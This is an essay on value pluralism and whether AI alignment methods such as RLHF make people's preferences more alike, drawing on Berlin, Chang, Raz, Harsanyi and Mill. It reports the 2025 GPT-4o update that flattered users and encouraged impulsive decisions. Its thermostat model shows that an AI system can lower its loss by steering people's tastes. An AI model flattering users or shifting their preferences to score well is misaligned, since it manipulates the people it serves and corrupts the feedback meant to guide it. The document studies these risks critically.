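# Value pluralism and the homogenisation of preferences in AI alignment

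## Preferences, values and how AI systems learn from them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Most deployed systems serve many people who want different things, though researchers often discuss alignment as if one system served one person. A system with many users can come to give nearly all of them what they want by adapting to their different preferences, or because those preferences become similar enough that one way of behaving suits almost everyone.

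OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026), and they use it for very different things. *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. It classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting a task done, and 11% as personal reflection, exploration or play. Users also differ in how they want ChatGPT to respond. According to the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, some want extremely direct and neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation, while most people want each at different times.

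These differences became public in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. Some subscribers had grown attached to GPT-4o's style, and OpenAI brought it back after they complained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised a personality for GPT-5 that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", iAfrica reported. Altman conceded with the words in brackets that some people love a style that annoys others. OpenAI has since added preset styles such as "friendly", "candid" and "cynical", and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

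Settings of this kind accommodate users who want different things. Default behaviour that hundreds of millions of people encounter every week might instead make their preferences more alike, if people who once wanted something else come to want what the default gives them. Finding out which is happening requires knowing what a preference is and how a system learns about it.

### Preference, value and alignment

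A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference is comparative, so someone who prefers tea to coffee may like both drinks or neither. It is also subjective, meaning that it belongs to a particular person or group, so preferring tea is different from claiming that tea is the better drink.

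Economists and AI researchers usually want to put numbers on preferences. If a person's rankings meet certain consistency conditions, a utility function can represent them on a single numerical scale, with higher numbers for preferred options. One condition is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Another is completeness, which requires that the person can compare any two options. Real people often don't meet this condition. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone may have no answer when asked whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

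People have also long disagreed about whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choice, with no reference to mental states. Most economists instead treat a preference as a state of mind, which choices reveal more or less well. The distinction matters for judging whether preferences have homogenised. If preferences are just patterns of choice, then a population that starts choosing alike has by definition come to prefer alike. If they are states of mind, the change in choices is only evidence of a change in preferences, and it could have other causes.

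A value here is something a person cares about on reflection and treats as a reason for preferring one thing to another, such as health, honesty or loyalty. This definition leaves open whether all values come down to a single basic one, which value pluralists deny. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. On this account, a preference ranking is the result of that process and leaves out most of the reasons and values behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that a ranking of A over B over C contains no information about why the person holds it.

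A person's preferences can conflict with their values. A smoker who is trying to quit may still want a cigarette one evening and buy a packet. She also values her health, and the next morning she would sincerely say that she wished the craving would go away. A system that learned only from her purchases would correctly infer that she wanted cigarettes that evening, but it would be wrong about what she values.

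Economists have tried to close the gap, and *Full-Stack Alignment* lists several attempts. Some welfare economists set aside choices that people make under addiction, while other writers would correct preferences for bias or look at people's preferences about their own preferences. All of these approaches require someone to decide which choices to discount, and the data do not determine which ones. Relying on what people say about themselves is not safe either. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to the attitude-behaviour gap, psychologists' term for the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. For example, some smokers who say they want to quit may only be repeating what their doctor wants to hear.

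Alignment has several definitions, and they do not all agree. In an early version of the concern, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that whoever gives a machine a purpose should make certain that it is the one "which we really desire" (quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). A common modern definition is that an AI system's goals, values and behaviour are consistent with what its creators or operators intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice researchers work on behaviour alone. In this working sense, alignment means ensuring that an AI system behaves as intended.

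The definition leaves open whose intentions count, and whether "intended" refers to preferences or to values. The field's usual answer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, is that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their preferences in aggregate. Much then depends on how preferences are aggregated, and in current language models a large part of that happens during training.

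### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a language model on people's preferences. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train the model on a large body of writing, and then on examples of good answers. RLHF follows in three steps. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with the request "Please suggest a drink".

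First, a human labeller compares two of the model's answers to the request, one suggesting coffee and one suggesting tea, and marks the one he or she prefers. The developers collect a large set of these judgements, covering many different requests.

They then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second program, which gives every answer a numerical score and stands in for the labellers from then on. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so the developers need an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a labeller choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and the wider the gap, the closer the choice comes to certainty. Writing *r* for a score, with a subscript for the answer it belongs to, the formula for two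 answers A and B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose that coffee has a score of 0.85 and tea a score of 0. Then *e* to the power 0.85 is about 2.34, *e* to the power 0 is 1, and the probability that a labeller picks coffee is 2.34 divided by 3.34, or about 70%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, which depends only on the gap between them. Developers fit the reward model by working backwards from the recorded judgements to the scores that make those judgements most probable. If 70 labellers out of 100 chose coffee, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

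A 70% preference for coffee over tea could come from two very different groups of labellers. Each labeller might pick coffee about seven times in ten, or seventy in a hundred might always pick coffee and the other thirty always tea. A reward model that gives each answer a single score comes out the same in both cases. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that RLHF implicitly assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats variation between people as noise. That variation may be large. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which trained labellers disagreed, with one another or with the researchers, in 23% and 37% of cases. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or hard questions, and some from real differences in what people want, but we can't tell from the rates alone how much comes from each.

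In the last step the developers train the language model itself. It answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds it back from drifting too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

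Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to request *x*. The letter π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the possible answers, and π with the subscript "ref" stands for those of the starting model. The first term is the average score of the answers. The second is the penalty, which is a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) multiplied by a weight, β, that the developers choose. They include the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model trained only to maximise the score can produce answers that score well but that people would not like.

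The drinks example can illustrate the effect of the weight β. Say the starting model suggests coffee half the time and tea half the time, and training could make it always suggest coffee. The average score would rise from 0.425 to 0.85, a gain of 0.425. The divergence between the two models is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With β at 1, the penalty is larger than the gain, so always suggesting coffee scores worse overall than the starting model. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, so always suggesting coffee scores much better, although 30 labellers in 100 chose tea. In bad cases, the result is what Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, in which minority preferences nearly disappear from a model's answers.

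Commercial training is more complicated than this. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Others have an AI system make some of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

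OpenAI published that account because the weighting had gone wrong. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. As with the smoker, what someone likes in the moment, which is what a thumbs-up records, may be a poor guide to what they would want from an assistant over a year.

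### Four things that can become uniform

People who worry that AI is making everyone the same may mean that models give similar answers, or that people are starting to act alike, prefer the same things or hold the same values. Each of these four claims needs its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What uniformity would look like | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Assistants suggest coffee to nearly everyone | Many sampled answers, from one model or several |
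| Behaviour | Nearly everyone orders coffee | Records of what people buy, write or do |
| Preferences | Nearly everyone ranks coffee above tea when both are equally easy to get | The same people's rankings, before and after |
| Values | People care about the same things when they choose a drink | The reasons people give and stand by on reflection |

Output homogeneity is similarity among the answers AI models give. Preference homogenisation is a reduction in the differences between people's preferences, whatever the cause. Models can give similar answers without making people's preferences more similar. For example, an assistant that recommends coffee to everyone does not change the preferences of anyone who ignores it. The two are easy to confuse because researchers can sample a model's answers in an afternoon, whereas measuring a change in people takes months and a comparison group.

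Inferring preferences from behaviour is no safer, as GPT-4o illustrates. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is compatible with either a large change in people's taste for the model's warmth or hardly any. OpenAI had brought the model back for paying subscribers, and by then it had built warmth settings into the newer models, so people could satisfy the same preference elsewhere. Others may have given up looking. Li adds that circumstances limit what people can do, and that people trade one aim against another. People are also inconsistent. In one pair of experiments that Li cites, about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Behaviour is better evidence of preference when the alternatives are still available and cost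 no more than before.

People can share a preference while holding different values. Two people may both have switched from coffee to tea, one for the sake of her heart and the other because his religion forbids coffee. Similarly, everyone in a town might crave a cigarette at ten in the evening, though some smoke gladly and others wish they could be rid of the craving. People who share values can also have different preferences. In Li's example, nurses and physicians work from the same bioethical principles, such as autonomy and justice, but may want different things from a medical AI system, since nurses may put more weight on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis.

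## What value pluralism claims, and whether it tells against uniform preferences

Nurses and physicians who start from the same principles can still want different things, because principles conflict and someone has to decide which gives way. Value pluralists think such conflicts will never disappear. They hold that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another or to some further value. It takes several extra premises to get from pluralism to the conclusion that a population whose preferences have become alike must have lost something, and some of the better arguments for variety do not depend on pluralism.

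### What pluralists claim

*Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, is the best-known statement of value pluralism. It attacks the old belief that all genuine values must be compatible, so that a perfect society could realise them all. Berlin argued that ordinary experience doesn't support this belief, since justice can conflict with generosity, public loyalties can conflict with private ones, and political equality leaves room for only a modest amount of individual liberty. He described human goals as "many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry". If they could all be graded on one scale, he thought, we could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule. He also held that we necessarily cannot have everything, so no amount of progress would change this.

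Almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable, such as friendship, knowledge and a good meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that monists and pluralists disagree about why these things are valuable. Monists think they are all valuable for the same reason, for example because they give pleasure, while pluralists deny that any single reason applies to them all.

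Value pluralism is different from relativism, which holds roughly that values are valid only for a particular person or culture. A pluralist can think that cruelty has no value, whoever enjoys it. Weinstock (1998) notes in *Moral pluralism* that pluralists accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. Pluralism is also different from the fact that people want different things, which could be true even if there were only one basic value and most people were confused about it.

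John Rawls made a different claim in *Political Liberalism* (1993). By "reasonable pluralism" he meant that people who live under free institutions will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life, even when they are all reasonable. The evidence on such questions is complex, and people with different experiences weigh it differently. Rawls thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to one outlook. His claim is about free societies, and he deliberately did not base it on any view about how many basic values there are, so a Catholic who believes in a single highest good can accept it as readily as Berlin could.

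Value pluralism could still be true if everyone in the world came to have the same values and preferences, since each person would still feel the conflict between, say, loyalty and justice. Such agreement would count against Rawls's claim that free institutions lead to lasting disagreement about values, but only if the world's institutions were in fact free. So agreement doesn't refute value pluralism, nor does pluralism alone imply that people ought to disagree.

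Berlin concluded from pluralism that people should be free to choose between ultimate ends, because they have to choose and no formula can settle the choice for them. But liberty is one of the competing values, so a pluralist has to allow, as Berlin did, that it sometimes gives way to the others. He accepted compulsory schooling, and wrote that we must weigh liberty against equality, justice, security and other claims. None of this means that a society is better the more its members' aims differ.

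### Choosing between two careers

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure for trading them off, which Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* takes to mean that no unit measures both. In her example, nobody can say that the intellectual satisfaction of a career in philosophy is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of a career in law. But the lack of a unit does not by itself make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life.

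Harder cases arise when neither option seems better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Say that she has looked into both careers and judges that neither would be better for her. It might seem to follow that they are equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that they are not:

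1. Neither career is better than the other for her.
2. The career in law with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid career in law is still not better than the career in music.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the better-paid career in law would beat music. By step 3 it does not, so they are not equally good.

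None of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) then holds between law and music. No set of scores can reproduce her judgements. If law and music both score 10, law with the pay rise scores slightly more than 10, which makes it better than music. If music scores at least as high as law with the pay rise, music was already better than law without it.

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable. On his account, reasons often make several options eligible without determining which to choose, and the chooser then picks whichever she wants. Chang finds this unsatisfying because the woman's wants, if relevant, should already have counted when she compared the careers, and if irrelevant, cannot justify her choice now.

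Chang proposes instead that the careers are on a par. Parity is a fourth way for two options to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Parity is most plausible when the options are very different in kind and roughly as good as each other overall. In her best-known argument for it, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo. She imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hack. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hack, so the two are comparable. A small difference in one respect surely cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo, must also be comparable with Mozart.

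The argument has the same structure as the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same illicit way. Boot rejects the premise about small differences and sides with Raz. Parity may still exist, but this argument supports it only weakly.

A monist can accept everything the woman says about her careers and deny that it reveals anything about value, because she may just not know which career is better. Someone who lifts two sealed boxes might say that neither feels heavier, and that adding a coin to the left-hand box makes no difference, even though one box is heavier. Ignorance would produce the same pattern of judgements as in steps 1 to 3.

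Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so you can't have missed some hidden fact. For larger choices, she argues that we only need to be certain enough to act, as when someone is sure enough that they switched off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. The dessert case is persuasive about immediate tastes, but nobody has that kind of authority on how a forty-year career will turn out. Chang is extrapolating from cases where ignorance is easy to rule out to cases where we are certain to be ignorant of a good deal.

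Other critics attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better career" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that law is better for her. Chang replies that if so, any arbitrary ruling could rationally settle the matter, and that this account therefore misses what makes such choices hard. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of comparative words that two things are always comparable if the word applies to both. They rely partly on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. If the standard for a good career is set so that law with the pay rise meets it and law without the rise does not, then music either meets it or doesn't. If it does, music is better than law without the rise. If it doesn't, law with the rise is better than music. Both results contradict the small-improvement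 argument.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle. The principle is open to some doubt, because a career might barely qualify as good in one way without being better than every career that narrowly fails to qualify as good in another.

The dispute matters for uniform preferences because it affects whether people who prefer different things must be making a mistake. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Twin sisters with the same talents, circumstances and values could then prefer different careers without either being mistaken. If there is always a hidden best answer, at least one twin is mistaken, unless the careers happen to be exactly equally good. But parity gives the twins no reason to differ, and both could prefer the same career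 without being mistaken.

### The case for a single value

Monism has more in its favour than pluralists tend to admit. People weigh friendship against money and health against pleasure, often with confidence, and an underlying common value would explain how. A monist can also explain why each item belongs on a list of values, for example because it contributes to well-being, while a pluralist who takes the values on the list as basic has no further explanation. Pluralists reply that a simpler explanation is no better if it is false. Bernard Williams thought it a powerful but baseless assumption that we can weigh two considerations only by finding a third that they share.

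Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone who rightly chooses a career in law over one in music may still regret giving up music, which seems odd if law simply gave her more of the same value. Thomas Hurka answered with a case that involves only one value. If you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, you should give the ten, and you can still be sorry that the first person got none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a partial success, because a strict monist has to class that regret as non-moral.

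A monist can also explain why no quantity of doughnuts seems to make up for a life without music. Each additional doughnut gives less pleasure than the last, whereas the tenth Johnny Cash song may be as enjoyable as the first.

In the form of monism closest to AI alignment, the only basic value is getting what one wants. This view accounts well for complicated choices, since everyone agrees that desires are complicated. But because of cases like the smoker's, most defenders count only informed desires or limit the relevant desires in some other way. Whatever justifies the limit looks like a second value. James Griffin, who defended an informed-desire account, saw the danger that such accounts become plausible only by ceasing to be about desire.

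The most impressive support for a single scale is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns how to rank outcomes for a whole society when some of the options are gambles. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These are completeness and transitivity, together with continuity (preferences vary smoothly with probabilities) and independence (mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not change which one a person prefers). He assumed that the society's ranking satisfies the same axioms. Finally, he assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. He proved that the society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

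$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i(x)$$

Here *W*(*x*) is the social value of outcome *x*, *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is its utility for person *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that person's weight. The formula omits a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

A case with two people shows how the premises work together. In one outcome Ann has a utility of 10 and Ben has 0, in another Ann has 0 and Ben has 10, and in a third both have 5. A coin toss between the first two gives each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal outcome, and society must be too. But society must also value the toss at the average of the two unequal outcomes. If those two are equally good, the equal outcome is exactly as good as each of them, so society cannot favour equality for its own sake. Repeating the reasoning with other probabilities shows that social value must rise linearly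 with each person's utility, which makes it a weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem does not fix the weights, and even equal weights would mean little without a way of comparing Ann's units with Ben's. Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether the utilities measure welfare or merely represent each person's rankings. The premise that society should obey the axioms is also disputed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that when only one person can have something, tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to Ann. Harsanyi's premises, however, make the two options equally good whenever it would be as good for Ben to have it as for Ann.

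The theorem also assumes that individual and social preferences are complete, which the small-improvement argument disputes, so the theorem cannot settle that argument. It also takes each person's preferences as given. If Ann cares about honour and Ben about comfort, the sum includes both. The proof does not show that society gains if someone teaches Ben to want what Ann wants. Berlin attacked the related idea that people can become free by getting rid of desires they cannot satisfy.

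### Can one utility function hold several values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the small-improvement problem to AI. Most methods for learning what people want produce a single utility or reward function, which puts all options on one scale and so always ranks any two of them or scores them as equal. Their example is a person who can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

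The Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF can turn a small improvement within one career into a strong preference between two careers. Suppose someone repeatedly asked to choose between careers in law and music picks each half the time, but picks law with the pay rise over law without it 19 times in 20. To match these choices, a reward model has to give law and music the same score and put law with the pay rise about 2.94 points higher (the natural logarithm of 19). Because it scores every option on a single scale, it must then predict that she would also choose the better-paid career in law over music 19 times in 20, when she might still choose each half the time.

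Other representations avoid this. One keeps a separate score for each value and ranks one option above another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, and music scores 3 and 8. A pay rise that takes law's security score to 8.1 makes law better than it was, but still not better than music. The drawback is that a system with these scores can't recommend either career over the other, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard that as an advantage. Otherwise, they warn, an AI system might steer people who had not yet formed a preference into particular careers because its program ranks those careers highest.

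A long-standing reply is that anyone with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose the woman has the better-paid law career. She may swap it for music, since neither is better, and then swap music for law without the pay rise, for the same reason. She now has something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Many decision theorists accept that rationality does not require complete preferences.

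This objection is weaker if the woman is merely uncertain which career is better, because a single utility function could then in principle be right about her, though nobody would know which one. The practical warning about career advice would still hold, since a system would have no more basis than she does for treating one answer as settled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that utility functions can be useful approximations, and that people are often willing to put their values on one scale within a narrow task. A route planner that trades minutes against tolls does little harm, but the same method is hard to defend for decisions about how to live.

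### From many values to many kinds of life

A pluralist who wants to show that something is lost when people become alike might argue as follows:

1. There are many basic values.
2. No single life can realise them all.
3. So a population of people who live similar lives realises fewer values than a population of people who live different ones.

The argument depends less on the first premise than it seems to. A monist who thinks pleasure is the only basic value can still hold that music and medicine produce it in different ways, and that a town with both is better off than a town with only one. The pluralist can add that the town with only medicine lacks something that more medicine would not make up for.

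The second premise is the most secure. It holds partly because people have limited time, and a longer life would ease that limit. But some ways of life exclude each other no matter how long people live. Nobody can live as a hermit while raising a large family, and someone who does one after the other will have a different kind of solitude from a person who gave up family for good. Values such as humour or honesty, by contrast, fit into almost any life, so the argument hardly applies to them.

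The third line does not follow as it stands, because everyone could hold the same mixed set of values. If a hundred people in a town all care about both music and medicine and divide their time evenly between the two, they live alike and the town has both. But it may not have a soloist or a surgeon, if becoming one takes most of a working life. The town therefore loses the values that require devotion and keeps the rest. The size of the loss depends on how much devotion excellence takes, which philosophy cannot settle.

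The hundred people could also share their values without living alike. They might all want the town to have good music and good medicine, and divide the work by talent or by drawing lots. Their lives would still vary, so the argument gives no reason to regret that their values are uniform. Incomparability makes this easier. If all hundred regard music and medicine as on a par, their values don't push them towards the same career. If instead they all rank medicine first, they will all try to become doctors, and many will fail to get a place. So the argument counts against uniform preferences about how to live one's own life, and much less against uniform values.

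The argument from value pluralism against uniform preferences also relies on an unstated premise, that it is worse for a population to realise fewer values. If every person in a uniform town leads a good life, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because of the uniformity. A pluralist could coherently say that it is bad in itself for the world to contain no hermits or soloists. But that position requires caring about which values exist somewhere as well as about how people's lives go, and someone can believe in many values without holding it.

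Pluralists' own view makes it hard to compare societies by counting the values they realise. Suppose a varied town realises five values modestly and a uniform one realises two of them superbly. If the values are incommensurable, there may be no answer to which town is better. A pluralist can safely prefer the varied town only when it has everything the uniform one has and something more. Since pluralists are not relativists, some differences also don't count at all, so a town realises no fewer values after losing the last person who enjoys cruelty.

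### Reasons for variety that a monist can accept

John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defended variety on grounds that do not depend on there being many basic values. Some readers take his division of pleasures into higher and lower as a form of pluralism, but his argument in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) does not rely on that division. Mill argued that because humanity is fallible, it should let people try different ways of living, much as it should let them hold different opinions. Others can then see how these "experiments of living" turn out. A population that has only lived in one way has no means of discovering that another would suit it better.

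If variety matters only because it helps people find the best way to live, it stops mattering once they have found it. Mill had a second argument that avoids this problem. He thought that people differ as plants do, and can no more flourish in one moral climate than all plants can in one physical climate. If he is right, no single way of life is best for everyone. But this argument only gives a reason to accommodate the differences that exist, and it loses its force if people really come to flourish in the same way.

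Mill saw that possibility and thought it a disaster. People who always follow custom, he wrote, end up with "no nature to follow". They have stopped judging and choosing for themselves, and need only the ability to imitate. Mill was objecting to how people arrive at their preferences, so his complaint applies equally to a crowd of conformists and to someone who copies a small and unusual group of friends. It would not apply to people who each thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion.

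In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that autonomy, the ideal of people being part authors of their own lives, requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man who lives in a pit with enough food and can decide only such matters as whether to eat now or later, or when to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day but has hardly any control over his life, and more choices of the same kind would not help him because his options lack variety. Raz adds that many options exist only because other people keep them going. Nobody can be a barrister where there are no courts, and by the same reasoning nobody can make a career of the clarinet if everyone else has lost interest in hearing it. In such cases, uniform preferences harm the people who would have wanted the lost option.

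Raz believed that the ideal of autonomy commits its supporters to a kind of pluralism, because people must have several options that are worth choosing and cannot all fit into one life. But a monist can accept this, since different lives might be good by the same measure. A more serious difficulty is that autonomy requires options to be available but places little constraint on how many people must take them up. A few hundred enthusiasts and a public subsidy might keep the clarinet going in a country where nearly everyone prefers something else. The argument therefore supports keeping minority ways of life alive, which is compatible with a large fall in variety. It also gives autonomy a weight that not everyone grants it. Berlin observed that most people in most periods have been willing to give up a good deal of individual liberty for security, status or virtue.

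Variety might also protect against moral error. If a whole population holds the same mistaken values, nobody is left to notice. Berlin made a related point about rigid standards, which he thought were bound to prove unsuited to some unforeseen human development. But variety can also reduce the share of people expected to be right. Suppose that exactly one of two moral outlooks is right, and the evidence gives the first a 60% chance. If everyone adopts the first, the expected share of people with the right outlook is 60%, with a 40% chance that nobody has it. If the population splits evenly, half the people are certain to be right. This rules out the possibility that everyone is wrong, but lowers the expected share who are right from 60% to 50%.

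Preserving a variety of moral outlooks, even though some will be mistaken, is worthwhile if the people who are right can persuade the rest, or if universal error would be far worse than widespread error. It is not worthwhile for outlooks we already have good reason to reject, and it has little benefit where people have converged by reasoning their way to the right answer. The argument also doesn't apply to tastes, since preferring tea is not a moral error. Variety can do more harm than good when a single mistaken group has the power to harm everyone, because each additional outlook is another chance for one of them to go disastrously wrong.

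## Serving preferences and changing them: the distinction

Whether or not uniform preferences are a loss, an AI system can have an incentive to produce them. Developers often judge a system by how well it gives people what they want, and it can do better on that measure either by adapting to people's preferences or by changing them.

### Three people and one thermostat

Suppose three colleagues share an office. Ines likes it at 18 degrees, Omar at 21 and Ruth at 24. Each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between their preferred temperature and the actual one, and the total loss is the sum of all three. With a single thermostat set to 21, Omar is comfortable, Ines and Ruth are each three degrees out, and the loss is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. Every other setting gives a higher loss, such as 4 + 1 + 16 = 21 at 20 degrees.

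The building's manager could reduce the loss to 0 by giving each of them a separate room and thermostat. The loss would also be 0 if Ines and Ruth came to like 21 degrees, and nobody would have to build anything. But separate rooms would give all three what they originally wanted, while the change of taste would give it only to Omar.

The same holds for any number of people. Write *p*<sub>*i*</sub> for the temperature that person *i* likes, *m* for the mean of those temperatures and *x* for the shared setting. Each gap is then the person's distance from the mean plus the distance from the mean to the setting. Squaring and adding up gives:

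$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-m)^2+n\,(m-x)^2$$

The cross terms disappear because distances above and below the mean cancel out. The first term on the right is the spread of preferences around their mean, which does not depend on the setting. The last term is 0 when the setting equals the mean, so the smallest possible loss with one shared output equals the spread. Better information about people's tastes cannot reduce the loss below this minimum, which would require separate outputs or different tastes.

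Now suppose that an AI system controls the thermostat and can also influence tastes, perhaps through what it tells people about healthy temperatures. Moving someone's taste by *d* degrees costs *c* times *d*², in the same units as discomfort. For a person whose taste is *g* degrees away from the room's temperature, the system minimises:

$$(g-d)^2+c\,d^2$$

The minimum is at *d* = *g*/(1 + *c*), which leaves a gap of *g* times *c*/(1 + *c*). The total loss, including the cost of moving tastes, is multiplied by the same factor, so the mean is still the best setting. Everyone therefore ends up at *c*/(1 + *c*) of their original distance from the mean.

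| Cost factor *c* | Tastes afterwards | Remaining discomfort | Cost of moving tastes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 18, 21, 24 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 19, 21, 23 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 19.5, 21, 22.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20, 21, 22 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Under this assumption, shifting tastes a little always reduces the total loss, however large *c* is, because the penalty for the first fraction of a degree is almost zero. Other assumptions, such as a flat penalty per degree, would protect people's tastes better. The system would then leave Ines's and Ruth's tastes alone once the penalty reached 6, the rate at which discomfort falls when someone is three degrees from their preferred temperature. A similar incentive to bring people's tastes closer together arises when the loss is disagreement itself.

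The result also depends on which tastes the loss uses. If it used the tastes that people arrived with, changing Ruth's mind would not reduce the loss. But then she would always count as uncomfortable at 21 degrees, even if she had come to like it for good reasons. Choosing between earlier and later preferences is a central problem in formal models of influence over time, such as those in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

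Researchers who study prediction also draw this distinction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews work on predictions that affect what they predict, and splits the loss after a system's release into the loss on people as they were before and the change in loss caused by people changing. In the office, with *c* at 1, these parts are 18 and −13.5, which leaves the remaining discomfort of 4.5. Learning means reducing the loss on people as they are, and steering means reducing it by changing them. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm with enough influence can steer people towards more predictable behaviour. But steering covers more than changing preferences. A shop that hides its rivals' products can change what people buy without changing what they would choose if they saw everything.

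### A separate model for each person

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes serving differing preferences by having machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, rather than installing one set of values in them. The machines would treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle there could be billions of models, one for every person on Earth. Russell thought this a reasonable demand, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. Gardels quotes the passage at length in *Human-Compatible AI*.

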